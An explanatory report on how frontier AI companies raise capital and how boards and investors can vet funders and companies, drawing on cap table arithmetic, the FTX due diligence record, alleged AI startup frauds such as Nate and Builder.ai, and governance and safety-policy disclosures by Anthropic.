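# Due Diligence and Red Flags in Frontier AI Investment: What Boards and Investors Can Check

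## How frontier AI companies raise money and who checks whom

A frontier AI company trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Training and running these models takes data centers full of specialised chips, and the company has to commit to most of that capacity years before it knows what customers will pay. Most firms cannot fund this from revenue, so they sell shares, borrow and in some cases accept donations. This report calls the investors, lenders and donors who supply the capital funders. Before a deal closes, each side can check the other, a process called due diligence.

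When Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, filed to list its shares in October 2026, *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reported that the company had $417 billion of future leases for computing and infrastructure. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put its total compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, compared with the $141 billion it had raised. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has chip and data center commitments of more than $665 billion, according to a July report cited in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026).

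A safety-focused company is an AI company that has publicly bound itself to a safety mission, by charter, governance or policy. Anthropic did so partly by incorporating as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files to sell shares to the public, gives its purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The directors of such a company must balance its purpose against shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people materially affected by its conduct. A funder who sits on the board, or whose money the directors cannot do without, can therefore affect the company's mission as well as its finances.

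### A funding round, step by step

Private companies sell new shares in rounds, which are usually named by letter (Series A, Series B and so on). Staff at the SEC, the US securities regulator, advise founders in *Ready to Raise CAPITAL* (2024) to prepare financial statements and a clear cap table, which records who owns which shares, before a round.

One investor, or a small group, then agrees to lead. The lead negotiates the price and main terms, and typically invests one of the largest amounts. Other investors join on much the same terms. The lead and the company outline the deal in a term sheet. The *Series A Term Sheet Template* from Y Combinator, a US startup accelerator, fits on one page.

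The pre-money valuation is what the parties agree the company is worth before the new money arrives, and the post-money valuation is that figure plus the new money. The price per share is the pre-money valuation divided by the number of shares. The parties also negotiate which shares to count. The model term sheet of the NVCA, the US venture capital association, uses a "fully diluted" count, which includes shares the company has only promised, such as options for employees.

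Investors in such rounds usually receive preferred shares, which pay out before ordinary shares if the company is sold or fails. They may also ask for a board seat, vetoes over certain decisions, and information rights, which are contractual rights to see accounts, budgets and similar documents. Y Combinator considers the vetoes fairly standard and treats the board's make-up as the control term that matters. Spark Capital, a venture firm, led Anthropic's $450 million Series C in May 2023 and gained board representation through its partner Yasmin Razavi, according to KSL's *Factbox-From Amazon to Google, the deep-pocketed investors in Anthropic*, a Reuters list from October 2026.

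Lawyers turn the term sheet into contracts, the investors wire the money, and the company issues the shares and updates its cap table. Large rounds often close in stages. OpenAI's round grew from $110 billion when it was announced in February 2026 to $122 billion by the end of March, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI closes record $122 billion round at $852 billion valuation* (2026). Investors can also commit money that they will pay only if certain conditions are met. Amazon agreed to put $50 billion into that round, but $35 billion of it depends on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026).

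### How to compute a stake, and how it shrinks

*Understanding the Basics of Cap Table Math in Start-Ups* (Business Law Today, 2024) gives a small example of how a new investment dilutes existing owners. Alice and Bob own a company with 1,000,000 shares, half each. An investor offers $1 million at a pre-money valuation of $15 million. The price is $15 million divided by 1,000,000, or $15 a share, so the investor gets 66,667 new shares. The post-money valuation is $16 million, and the investor owns 1/16 of the company, or 6.25%. Alice and Bob each keep their 500,000 shares, but each now owns a little under 47% of the company.

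Suppose a second investor then puts in $10 million at a pre-money valuation of $40 million. The share price rises to $37.50, and the company issues another 266,667 shares.

| Shareholder | At the start | After the first round | After the second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 500,000 (50%) | 500,000 (46.9%) | 500,000 (37.5%) |
| Bob | 500,000 (50%) | 500,000 (46.9%) | 500,000 (37.5%) |
| First investor | none | 66,667 (6.25%) | 66,667 (5%) |
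| Second investor | none | none | 266,667 (20%) |

This shrinking is dilution. For anyone who does not buy in the new round, the rule is:

new stake = old stake × (pre-money valuation ÷ post-money valuation)

The first investor's stake falls to 6.25% × 40/50 = 5%. That stake is worth 5% of $50 million, or $2.5 million, and the investor paid $1 million for it. Dilution reduces a holder's share of the votes, but it reduces the holder's wealth only if the share price falls.

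Companies often borrow through convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares later, and set aside a pool of stock options for staff. A second version of the example in Business Law Today counts both before the new investor arrives, and the founders' joint stake after the round is 74.84% instead of 93.75%. A list of current shareholders can therefore give a badly wrong picture of who will own the company in a year or two. The amounts can be large at frontier companies. Amazon valued its position in Anthropic at about $74 billion in an April 2026 filing, and $42.2 billion of that was convertible notes, according to *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026).

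### Who stands behind an investor

The simplest type of investor is the angel investor, whom the SEC (2024) describes as generally a wealthy individual who puts their own money directly into young businesses. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's $124 million Series A in 2021, and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt has also invested personally. An angel investor named on the cap table is normally also the owner of the money invested.

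Venture fund managers pick the companies and sign the papers, but most of the money comes from limited partners, who usually have no say in the choices. The Information's *Why Anthropic’s VC Investors Aren’t Letting Go* mentions endowments and foundations among those who invest in such funds. A university may therefore profit from Anthropic without having decided to back it. A fund can also hold money from someone the company would have rejected as a direct investor, and the company will not learn of it unless it asks.

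Corporate investors invest their own company's money, often for commercial as well as financial reasons, and the same firm can be an AI company's supplier, lender and shareholder. Anthropic has committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud services over ten years, while Amazon invests in Anthropic and resells its models. Google held roughly 14% of Anthropic by Nolan's account, under a contractual cap of 15%. The contracts that Anthropic published with its listing documents include $42 billion of notes from the chip designer Broadcom, at 9% interest in normal conditions (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). The notes never pay out cash and instead stand in for rent that Anthropic owes Broadcom for chips.

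A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned investment fund. GIC is one of Anthropic's larger backers. It manages Singapore's foreign reserves, according to its copy of the Anthropic (2026) funding release. Funds from Qatar and Abu Dhabi have also invested in Anthropic.

Investors can also hold a stake through a special purpose vehicle (SPV), an entity set up to hold a single investment on behalf of other people. The cap table lists only the vehicle, which may represent a handful of well-known investors or several hundred strangers. One vehicle can also own a stake in another. The beneficial owner is the person who ultimately owns or controls the entity, however many layers are in between.

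Outsiders often know even less. Deutscher noted that when OpenAI received $11 billion in November 2026, the people who told Bloomberg about it did not name the backers.

### From one cheque to dozens

On March 31, OpenAI (2026) reported $122 billion of committed capital at a post-money valuation of $852 billion. The commitments would buy about 14% of the company if investors fund all of them at that price. Amazon, the chipmaker Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank anchored the round. SoftBank led it with the venture firm a16z, D. E. Shaw Ventures, the Abu Dhabi fund MGX, the private equity firm TPG and accounts advised by T. Rowe Price. Individuals invested more than $3 billion through their banks.

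Anthropic followed on May 28, raising $65 billion at a post-money valuation of $965 billion and selling just under 7% of the company (Anthropic, 2026). Altimeter Capital, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital led the round, with Capital Group, Coatue, D1 Capital Partners, GIC, ICONIQ and XN as co-leads. The announcement lists 18 other significant investors, among them Blackstone, Fidelity, MGX and Singapore's Temasek, and three memory-chip makers: Micron, Samsung and SK hynix. Large cloud companies had already promised about $15 billion of the total, including $5 billion from Amazon.

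That round was more than 500 times as large as the Series A five years earlier, and the change in bargaining position is at least as important as the change in size. A young company may have one serious offer and a few months of cash. If its board has doubts about the funder, the alternative may be to stop work, and every check takes time the company does not have. Anthropic was closer to this position in 2022, when most of a round came from the founder of the crypto exchange FTX and people around him. A company with thirty-odd investors waiting to join a round can turn away any ordinary one of them with little effect on the round.

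But a round with many investors can still depend on a few of them. Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank together pledged $110 billion of OpenAI's $122 billion, about 90%, so turning away any of the three would have been harder than turning away a smaller investor. Investor demand can also fall. By December OpenAI was seeking no more than $20 billion at a target valuation of $1.25 trillion, down from a September plan for $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more, because investor interest had fallen short, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). A late-stage company can refuse money more easily than an early-stage one, though how easily depends on the year and the investor.

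A listed company cannot vet everyone who buys its stock on an exchange, though it can still vet those who buy from it directly. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion and stood to raise about $79.4 billion. The company set aside up to 20% of the shares for retail investors, according to *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026). Seven strategic partners, including Google and Nvidia, agreed to buy $26 billion of non-voting stock directly from Anthropic alongside the offering.

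### What a bad funder can cost

If a funder paid an AI company with stolen money, or paid while insolvent, the people winding up the funder's affairs may sue to get the payment back. Lawyers call this a clawback, and it can come long after the company has spent the money on chips. A funder who promised several instalments may also fail before paying the second, leaving the company with leases it signed expecting the full amount. When a funder goes bankrupt, its shares in the company go up for sale, possibly to a buyer the company would never have chosen.

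A company can lose its independence even if no investor holds a majority of the votes. A board seat gives a funder a say in every large decision, and a veto lets it block some of them. Conditional funding gives it less visible influence. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, as Rijo reports from the exhibits. This isn't improper, and Google is a well-known funder, but a company that needs the next instalment has a reason to ship a product on schedule, even when its safety staff want another month of testing. Anthropic issues non-voting shares to its strategic partners, but these don't remove that kind of pressure.

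Security is a particular worry in this industry because a trained model is a set of files, and whoever copies them has most of what the company spent billions to make. An investor does not need those files to judge the business, but board papers, site visits and technical briefings can bring a hostile funder closer to them. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign investments for national security risk. *Venture Capital Financing Update*, from the law firm Crowell & Moring, advises investors and companies in sensitive fields to address CFIUS questions at the start of a deal.

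Reputation is the hardest of these to price. A safety-focused company asks employees, customers and governments to believe that it will sometimes put its mission ahead of revenue. Taking money from someone with a record of fraud or abuse makes that harder to believe, even if the funder has no voting rights.

### Checks in both directions

In most startup deals, the investor does due diligence on the company by reading its accounts and contracts, talking to customers, and asking whether the technology works. The company can examine the investor too. It needs to know who the beneficial owner is and where the money in the deal came from (the source of funds). This is different from how the investor became rich (the source of wealth), because a person who built an honest business twenty years ago could be paying today with someone else's deposits. The company will also want to know how the investor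 has treated other companies.

Y Combinator points out that the terms an investor insists on during negotiation can reveal which risks the investor sees in the company. A board can also use those terms to judge what the investor wants. For example, an investor with half a percent of the shares who presses for a board seat or regular access to research staff probably wants something other than a return.

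A demand like that is a red flag, meaning a finding that raises the probability of serious wrongdoing or harmful influence and calls for more checking. Red flags are common, and many have innocent explanations. For example, an honest fund may hold its stake through a company in a tax haven because its limited partners live in a dozen countries. The right response is to ask for the owners' names and documents that prove them. A disqualifier is a finding that is enough by itself to justify refusing the money. If the documents show that the beneficial owner is under US sanctions that bar the deal, an American company must refuse the money.

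## What venture investors check before investing, and what they miss

Most research on due diligence in startup deals covers how venture capital firms check companies they might back. Some of these firms own shares in frontier AI companies, and people often take a well-known firm's investment as a sign that someone competent has already examined the business. How reliable that sign is depends on how much the firms check and what they look for.

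### What a typical deal gets

In *How do venture capitalists make decisions?*, Gompers, Gornall and colleagues (2019) surveyed 885 venture capitalists at 681 firms between November 2015 and March 2016, and later interviewed 29. For each deal it closed, the average firm considered about 100 companies, met the managers of 28, discussed ten at a partners' meeting and began formal due diligence on about five. During due diligence, the firm calls more references, analyses the industry and compares the company with its peers. If satisfied, it offers a term sheet.

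The average deal took 83 days to close. In that time the firm spent 118 hours on due diligence, or about ten hours a week, and called ten references.

| | All firms | Early-stage specialists | Late-stage specialists | IT specialists | California firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days to close a deal | 83 | 73 | 106 | 59 | 65 |
| Hours of due diligence | 118 | 81 | 184 | 76 | 81 |
| References called | 10 | 8 | 13 | 10 | 11 |

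Investors who specialize in IT, the closest category to AI, spent less than two working weeks of one person's time on each deal. Most of the firms were small, though, with a median fund of $120 million. A sovereign wealth fund putting billions into Anthropic can assign far more people to due diligence.

When the researchers asked what mattered in choosing a company, 95% of venture firms mentioned the management team and 47% ranked it first. Only 37% ranked any feature of the business first, such as its product or market. Late-stage investors put somewhat more weight on the business than on the team. Investors most often wanted a team to have ability, followed by industry experience, passion, entrepreneurial experience and teamwork. Honesty isn't in that ranking, perhaps only because the survey didn't offer it as an option.

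Venture investors rely heavily on informal judgment. About 44% of respondents said they often make investment decisions on gut feeling, and 20% said they don't forecast a company's cash flows. Only 11% analyse their past investments quantitatively, which means few firms can systematically learn which of their checks were worth the time.

These answers are self-reported and probably make the industry look better than it is. Between 19% and 37% of the business school alumni the researchers contacted responded, but only 4% of the people they found through a commercial database did. The median respondent ranked their firm's previous fund in the top quarter of all funds. Either successful investors were more likely to respond, or many respondents overrated their returns and may have overrated their diligence too.

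The survey also predates today's AI tools. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Venture Capital*, Hellmann, Gansäuer and colleagues (2026) interviewed practitioners who are adopting such tools. They found that the tools speed up the search for deals and due diligence, while people still make the final decision. The tools should help an investor get through a company's documents faster, but they help much less when the company is hiding the important ones.

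### The investors who checked FTX

FTX, a crypto exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, also invested in Anthropic, collapsed in November 2022. It had passed billions of dollars, much of it customers' money, to Alameda Research, a trading firm he also controlled. A jury convicted him of fraud a year later. Several of the world's most experienced investors had examined FTX and bought shares, and two published accounts of what they had done.

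Sequoia Capital, one of the most successful American venture firms, invested in FTX in July 2021 at an $18 billion valuation and lost $213.5 million across two funds. In a letter to its limited partners, quoted in Mollman (2022), *VC giant Sequoia writes down $214 million investment in FTX to zero*, Sequoia called its due diligence "rigorous" and pointed out that FTX had about $1 billion of revenue and more than $250 million of operating income in 2021. This is a weak defence because Sequoia invested halfway through that year, so it can't have relied on the full-year results. More importantly, an exchange can profit from fees while its customers' deposits are missing. According to The Block's *Sequoia Capital apologizes to investors after $150 million FTX loss*, which relayed a Wall Street Journal report, Sequoia's partners later apologised to investors, said they believed Bankman-Fried had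 misled them and promised better due diligence.

Temasek, the Singaporean state investor that now also backs Anthropic, gave a fuller account in its *FTX Statement and FAQs* (2022). It spent about eight months on due diligence, from February to October 2021, and skipped FTX's July round because it hadn't finished. Its staff reviewed audited financial statements, which showed a profit. Outside lawyers in the main jurisdictions examined licences, sanctions compliance and anti-money-laundering controls. Temasek also commissioned a cybersecurity review and interviewed employees, people in the industry and other investors. It then invested $210 million for about 1% of FTX's international business and $65 million for about 1.5% of the US one, and lost the full $275 million.

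Temasek rightly asked how separate Alameda was from FTX and whether the exchange gave it preferential treatment. FTX answered with contractually binding confirmations, which Temasek accepted. Such confirmations let an investor sue if they are false, but a claim against a bankrupt company is worth little. They also don't establish whether the statements are true.

Temasek could have asked for an independent accountant to inspect Alameda's account on FTX, including its balance, its credit limit and any special settings. John Ray, the restructuring specialist who took over FTX in bankruptcy, told the court that the exchange had secretly exempted Alameda from parts of its automatic liquidation system, which closed other customers' positions when their losses grew too large. He also reported that FTX had no accurate list of its bank accounts and the people authorised to sign for them, and that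 many companies in the group had never held a board meeting.

Ray's findings suggest four requests that an outsider with no expertise in crypto could have made:

- a list of every bank account and who can move money out of it
- minutes of recent board meetings
- a reconciliation, by an independent accountant, of what customers had deposited with what the exchange held
- a record of every loan to, and special arrangement with, a company the founder owned

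Temasek argues that outside investors have limited access and that a small group can hide a fraud from due diligence. That's partly right, since a founder who lies in a contract may also forge a bank list. But forging years of minutes and reconciliations takes more work than signing a confirmation, and it usually requires help from people who might refuse. If a company can't produce these records, the investor also has a reason to stop.

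Temasek also argues, more persuasively, that due diligence on the scale of a takeover is "neither feasible nor the market norm" for a stake of 1% to 1.5%. But a late-stage company may have two dozen investors with small stakes. If each checks in proportion to its stake, none does full due diligence, yet the cap table looks as though two dozen institutions have approved the company.

The buyer of a whole company has stronger reasons to investigate than a venture investor, because it takes on any shortfall. As FTX ran out of cash, the rival exchange Binance signed a non-binding letter to buy it and withdrew a day later, citing its due diligence and news reports about customer funds. The crisis was already public by then, so Binance's quick withdrawal doesn't prove that Sequoia or Temasek could have found the shortfall in a day.

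Temasek did notice gaps in FTX's leadership and ways to improve its approach to regulation. It encouraged the company to hire experienced executives, which FTX did, but Temasek invested without waiting for all of these changes. Requiring FTX to fix the gaps before the investment would have given Temasek more leverage than encouragement, though new executives might not have found the fraud either.

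### Why checks weaken when investors compete

Venture investors expect most of their investments to disappoint. Amnesty International's *Risky Business* (2021) cites an estimate that almost 70% of venture-backed startups never give their investors a profitable exit. It also reports that Accel Partners put $12.7 million into Facebook in 2005 and made more than $9 billion when the company went public. An investor who backs a fraud loses the stake, but passing on the next Facebook means missing a gain several hundred times as large. Temasek's FTX shares had cost 0.09% of its portfolio, and Sequoia's main FTX holding was less than 3% of the fund that held it. Another month of checking can therefore look riskier than the fraud it might uncover, particularly if a competitor is ready to sign.

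Fu and Taylor (2024), in *Due Diligence and the Allocation of Venture Capital*, tested whether investors behave this way. They used anonymous mobile phone location data for roughly 22,000 US deals between 2018 and 2023. They treated a phone's owner as a likely employee of a venture firm or startup if the phone appeared near that company's office on at least five working days a month for two months. Then they added up the hours that each side's likely employees spent at the other's office in the 18 months before the investment.

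When twice as many rival investors were meeting a startup, the investor that eventually got the deal spent 13% fewer hours with it. Meeting time was 15% to 34% lower when deal activity in the sector was one standard deviation higher. Investors with twice as many recent deals per employee spent 22% less time in meetings. Corporate investors, hedge funds and other asset managers also met startups less than traditional venture firms did. This matters to frontier AI companies because these investors now supply much of the money in their largest rounds.

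Phone signals can't show what anyone discussed, and they miss video calls, phone calls and document reviews. In deals with at least one detected meeting, Fu and Taylor counted an average of 32 hours, compared with the 118 hours investors reported in the survey. Investors might also need fewer meetings with founders they already know. Still, the pattern fits what investors told reporters when the market cooled in 2022. The Information reported that the investment firm Insight had withdrawn a term sheet after checking references, an outcome "nearly unheard of a year ago". It also reported that investors were taking longer over deals because they no longer had to rush to beat competitors.

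In a hot market, the offer can even come before the checks. Gompers and colleagues note that firms sometimes offer a "preemptive" term sheet before formal due diligence, to lock up a deal. The firm can still check afterwards and withdraw, as Insight did. But by then its partners have committed themselves in front of the founders, and any bad news has to be strong enough to change a decision they have already made.

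In most of Fu and Taylor's tests, deals with less diligence had about the same average returns as other deals, but their results varied more, with more very good and very bad outcomes. Using a simple economic model, they estimate that doubling the hours spent on diligence would create extra value equal to about 6% of the amount invested, or nearly 20% under other assumptions. A fund with fifty companies can tolerate a wider spread of outcomes more easily than an AI company choosing its main funder, because one bad choice of funder can do lasting damage to the company.

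Investors under time pressure also rely on one another. More than 30% of the deals in the Gompers survey came through professional networks, and another 20% came from other investors. Temasek interviewed other investors about FTX and mentions the company's existing outside backers. It says it trusted Bankman-Fried partly because of views others had expressed. If one investor relies on a second, who relied on a third, the three names on the cap table may represent only one investor's due diligence. A board that hears Sequoia is investing should therefore ask what Sequoia verified itself and whether it will share that work.

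An investor with a small stake usually has no board seat after the deal. Temasek didn't have one at FTX and relied on conversations with the company's managers. A director can demand minutes and accounts and question the auditor, but these powers help only if the board meets.

### How founders judge investors

Founders choosing between offers have good reason to look into each investor's past conduct, because that investor might one day replace them. Venture firms told Gompers and colleagues that they are relatively inflexible about board control and about who gets paid first if a company is sold. Earlier research by Baker and Gompers, cited in the same paper, found that only about a third of venture-backed companies still had a founder as chief executive when they went public.

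Founders will accept a lower price for their shares from an investor with a good reputation. In 2004 David Hsu published a study of startups that had received offers from several venture firms at once, so he could compare bids for the same company. Founders were about three times as likely to accept an offer from a firm with a high reputation, and those firms paid 10% to 14% less for their shares. Alice and Bob's first investor got 6.25% of their company for $1 million, at a pre-money valuation of $15 million. At a 10% discount, the valuation would be $13.5 million, and a reputable investor would get 6.9% for the same money.

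Hsu's result shows how much founders valued an investor's reputation, but not whether reputable investors behaved better. His sample was also limited to startups attractive enough to have a choice of investors. A 2012 paper by Vladimir Atanasov, Vladimir Ivanov and Kate Litvak on lawsuits against venture firms provides more direct evidence about behavior. Older and larger firms with more deals were less likely to be sued, and firms that were sued lost business afterwards compared with similar firms. This suggests that investors who depend on a steady flow of deals risk losing business if they mistreat people.

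However, lawsuits are a rough measure of conduct. Some defendants have done nothing wrong, and some founders with a real grievance settle quietly because they hope to raise money again. The deterrent is also weaker for funders outside the venture business. A newly rich individual making a single large investment doesn't need other founders' goodwill, and a state has many goals besides winning the next deal. For both, counting past deals is a poor substitute for asking people who have dealt with them.

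A founder can also gain credibility from his investors' reputations. Money from Sequoia and Temasek made Bankman-Fried look more trustworthy to anyone considering doing business with him, including companies he was offering money to, but neither investor had checked him on those companies' behalf.

### Checks for harm, and for where the money came from

Some investors also check whether a company might hurt people. Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, the most widely used standard for this, an investor should identify the harms its investments might cause, try to prevent them and report publicly on what it did. For a 2021 report, Amnesty International looked for such a process at 50 of the largest venture firms and three startup accelerators. It searched their websites and wrote to each one, and six replied. Only Atomico had a process that might meet the UN standard.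 Another eight said they did some human rights, environmental or social checks, but gave too little detail to judge. Amnesty found no evidence of any human rights process at the other 44.

In *Silicon Shadows* (2023), Amnesty International and the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, a non-profit, scored 12 large funders of generative AI out of 16 for their public commitments, policy, due diligence and support for the companies they fund. Techstars scored 12, Insight Partners 8 and General Catalyst 6. The other nine scored zero, including Sequoia and Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which have since helped to lead funding rounds at Anthropic and OpenAI respectively.

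None of the 12 firms answered the letters, so a zero means that Amnesty found no public evidence. Both reports acknowledge that a firm may do checks it doesn't publish. Amnesty concludes that little had changed since 2021, but its second study covered a different and much smaller group, which makes a trend hard to establish. The later report also makes at least one factual error, describing DALL-E, an image model that OpenAI built, as a company that OpenAI acquired. The scores are good evidence that most of these firms had made no public promise that anyone could hold them to, but weaker evidence about what happens inside the firms.

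In a more recent survey, Reframe Venture, which promotes responsible investing, questioned 56 venture investors between September 2025 and February 2026. Fehlinger (2026), in *Pioneering VC Survey*, reports that 73% of them believed companies with stronger responsible data and AI practices were more likely to succeed financially. But only 14%, or about eight people, rated their own firm's ability to assess AI risk as "good", and 27% thought their firm had enough expertise, according to ImpactAlpha's *VCs agree responsible AI is good business*, an article by the survey's research lead. The industry association UK Private Capital (2026) noted that fewer than half included responsible AI in their due diligence.

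The sample is small, and the organisers have an interest in finding a gap because they offer training and a due diligence tool to address it. But investors who answer a survey on responsible AI are probably more interested in the subject than most. If fewer than half of them include it in due diligence, the share across the industry may well be lower. An AI company with a strict safety policy shouldn't assume that its investors understood the policy, or what it might cost them, before they bought shares.

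This research has fewer examples of venture funds checking where their own money comes from. Of the 12 firms in Amnesty's second report, only Techstars said it considered human rights when choosing its limited partners. The investors in the Gompers survey spend their hours and reference calls mostly on judging whether a startup will make money. Temasek's lawyers reviewed FTX's controls against money laundering, but they did so to see whether the exchange complied with financial regulations. None of this shows an AI company how a venture fund's limited partners got their money. When the company asks the fund who they are, it should also ask what the fund did to check them.

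## What investors can check in a frontier AI company

Investors who don't want to rely only on another firm's reputation can check five things about an AI company: whether its product and revenue are real, who controls it, whether its safety promises are binding, whether its staff can report problems, and how much lawsuits and accidents could cost it. A private company shows most of the necessary documents only to investors it wants, while a publicly traded company has to publish many of them.

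### Are the product and revenue real?

Tyler Shultz, who helped expose the fraud at the blood-testing company Theranos, warned in October 2026 that AI companies can easily fake abilities. Constantin (2026), in *Theranos whistleblower says AI lab NDAs are ‘likely illegal’*, quotes him saying it's hard to tell a truly new product from a "ChatGPT wrapper", which mostly passes its users' requests to another company's model.

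Outsiders can test frontier AI companies' public models, so these companies have less room for this deception than smaller startups do. The table compares what four of these startups told investors or lenders with what US authorities allege or later accounts showed.

| Company | Money raised | Claim | Later figure | A check that could have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nate, a shopping app | over $40 million | AI automates over 90% of purchases | effectively zero | unannounced test purchases |
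| AllHere, school software | nearly $10 million | $3.7 million revenue in 2020 | about $11,000 | calls to the school districts |
| GameOn, chatbots | over $60 million | over $10 million in cash | $0.37 | balance sent directly from the bank to an auditor |
| Builder.ai, app-building software | over $450 million | $220 million sales in 2024 | about $55 million | proof of payment and delivery for each large sale |

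The figures for Nate, AllHere and GameOn come from company statements or from charges, which are allegations. Nate's founder, Albert Saniger, told investors that AI completed purchases on shopping sites. According to the US Department of Justice's *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre secretly did the work by hand. Investors saw demonstrations, but the SEC claims that Saniger had engineers standing by to complete the test purchases, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025).

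Saniger also restricted access to the dashboard that tracked automation and called the data a trade secret. An investor could have made access a condition of the deal. They could also have requested the payroll and asked why a company whose software supposedly did the work was paying hundreds of people in a call centre. Fortune (2025) noted after the indictment that The Information had reported in 2022 that Nate used human labour.

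AllHere's founder, Joanna Smith-Griffin, allegedly listed New York City's education department as a customer when it had no contract with the company. The US Department of Justice's *CEO Of Artificial Intelligence Startup Company Charged With Defrauding Investors* (2024) also says AllHere had about $494,000 in cash when she claimed it had $2.5 million. Two of her investors had board seats, but this didn't protect them while the figures they saw came through her. They found out by accident when an outside accountant sent the accounts directly to one of them, according to Axios' *AllHere founder arrest shows it's easy for startups to scam VCs* (2024). Smith-Griffin pleaded not guilty in December 2024, Inner City Press (2024) reported.

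A bank statement can be counterfeit even if a board member collects it at the bank. One of GameOn's board members went to the bank with the company's chief executive, Alexander Beckman, to collect a statement showing millions of dollars. The SEC claims that a bank employee had been asked by email to print a counterfeit and leave it in an envelope, according to Fortune (2025). In its indictment, the US Department of Justice also alleges that Beckman used the names of at least seven real people, with fake emails and signatures. Investors therefore need to find their own contact at the bank or customer rather than use a phone number from the founder.

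Even large, experienced investors can miss problems, as they did at Builder.ai. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund led a $250 million round in 2023, and Microsoft was also one of the company's biggest backers, according to Hamill-Stewart (2025), in *Qatar-backed Builder.ai collapses with sales in doubt*. The company had booked sales through middlemen who left bills unpaid for long periods. DealStreetAsia's *Potentially bogus sales, revised down revenues triggered Builder.ai collapse* noted that its auditor had long-standing ties to its founder.

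A list of unpaid bills sorted by age would have exposed the first problem, but another alleged scheme was harder to detect. DealStreetAsia's *Builder.ai faked revenue with India's VerSe Innovation through round-tripping*, citing Bloomberg, reported that Builder.ai and VerSe, an Indian media company, billed each other for similar amounts between 2021 and 2024 without exchanging any services. VerSe's co-founder Umang Bedi called the allegation false in Storyboard18's *Builder.ai accused of faking millions in sales through Dailyhunt-owner VerSe dealings*. If money moves in both directions, matching invoices to bank receipts won't reveal the problem. The investor has to look for companies that appear as both customer and supplier, then ask for proof that each side delivered something.

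Jungle Ventures, one of Builder.ai's investors, brought in an independent auditor in 2025, who found about $50 million of revenue for 2024. By then the company had borrowed $50 million from a group led by Viola Credit, based on its inflated forecast. Viola seized $37 million from the company's accounts, leaving $5 million (Bloomberg, *Microsoft-Backed Builder.ai Set for Bankruptcy After Cash Seized*, 2025), while shareholders had no comparable way to get their money out.

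Anthropic's accounts are much better evidence than a startup's pitch because, under US securities law, investors can sue a company, its directors and its underwriters over material falsehoods in a registration statement. The SEC doesn't vouch for the document, though, and Anthropic must say so on the cover.

Investors should also check what date a company's accounts run to. Anthropic's October filing gave full results only to June. Based on these, Mowshowitz called the company profitable. He cited $3.9 billion of positive cash flow in the first half and treated an $80 billion net loss as mostly an accounting effect of its rising share price. Five days later, an amended filing showed an operating loss of $567 million for the third quarter, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second. Anthropic attributed the change mainly to $5 billion of computing power rented at short notice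 and $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

The amendment also put Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases at about $895 billion, or roughly 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate of $17 billion a quarter. Quarterly revenue had grown twelvefold in a year, so the company may be able to afford this, but the commitments remain if growth stops. An investor should also ask how much of the revenue comes from shareholders. Anthropic has disclosed its deals with Amazon, and they cover real services, unlike the alleged VerSe invoices, but shareholders' demand may still be less reliable than that of unrelated customers.

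### Who can overrule whom?

A company's charter sets out the rights of each class of shares, and a prospectus explains them. The quickest way to read either is to take one decision at a time and write down who can make it and who can reverse it. Four questions cover most of what an investor needs:

- Who elects and removes most of the directors?
- Who has the most votes on everything else, such as a merger?
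- Who can change the rules that grant those powers?
- What happens to the powers when the founders leave?

Anthropic's prospectus covers much of this on its cover page. A trust with no financial stake elects most of the directors, and the founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on general matters. Mowshowitz read further and concluded that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, although the cover gives the impression that nobody can. He also concluded that the trust will gain power once enough founders have left. Investors can check the details in the sections on governance, capital stock and governance risks, and then in the charter itself, which Anthropic filed as an exhibit.

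Investors knew much less before the company published these documents. The data firm PitchBook (2026), which scored Anthropic before the filing, listed founder control and the trust's status as unknowns. It gave governance 8 points, with a possible range of 5.5 to 8.5, the widest range in its scorecard. Anyone investing billions then should have demanded the charter and every side agreement that changes voting rights.

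The formal rules can also mislead investors about who holds power. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Microsoft, the company's largest investor, had no board seat and no vote on the dismissal. Altman was back within five days, after nearly all of OpenAI's staff had threatened to leave. The charter gave the directors the power to remove him, but they couldn't keep the company running without its employees. An investor should therefore ask whose departure could stop the company from operating.

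### Do the safety commitments bind?

A company can keep a safety promise for years and then rewrite it, so an investor should compare every dated version. Anthropic makes this fairly easy for its Responsible Scaling Policy, which covers catastrophic risks from its models. It has published nine versions, five of them from 2026.

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. It dropped this unilateral commitment in February 2026. The current text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), describes the policy as voluntary. It separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic declines to follow alone.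 It presents the targets in the company's safety roadmap as public goals, not hard commitments.

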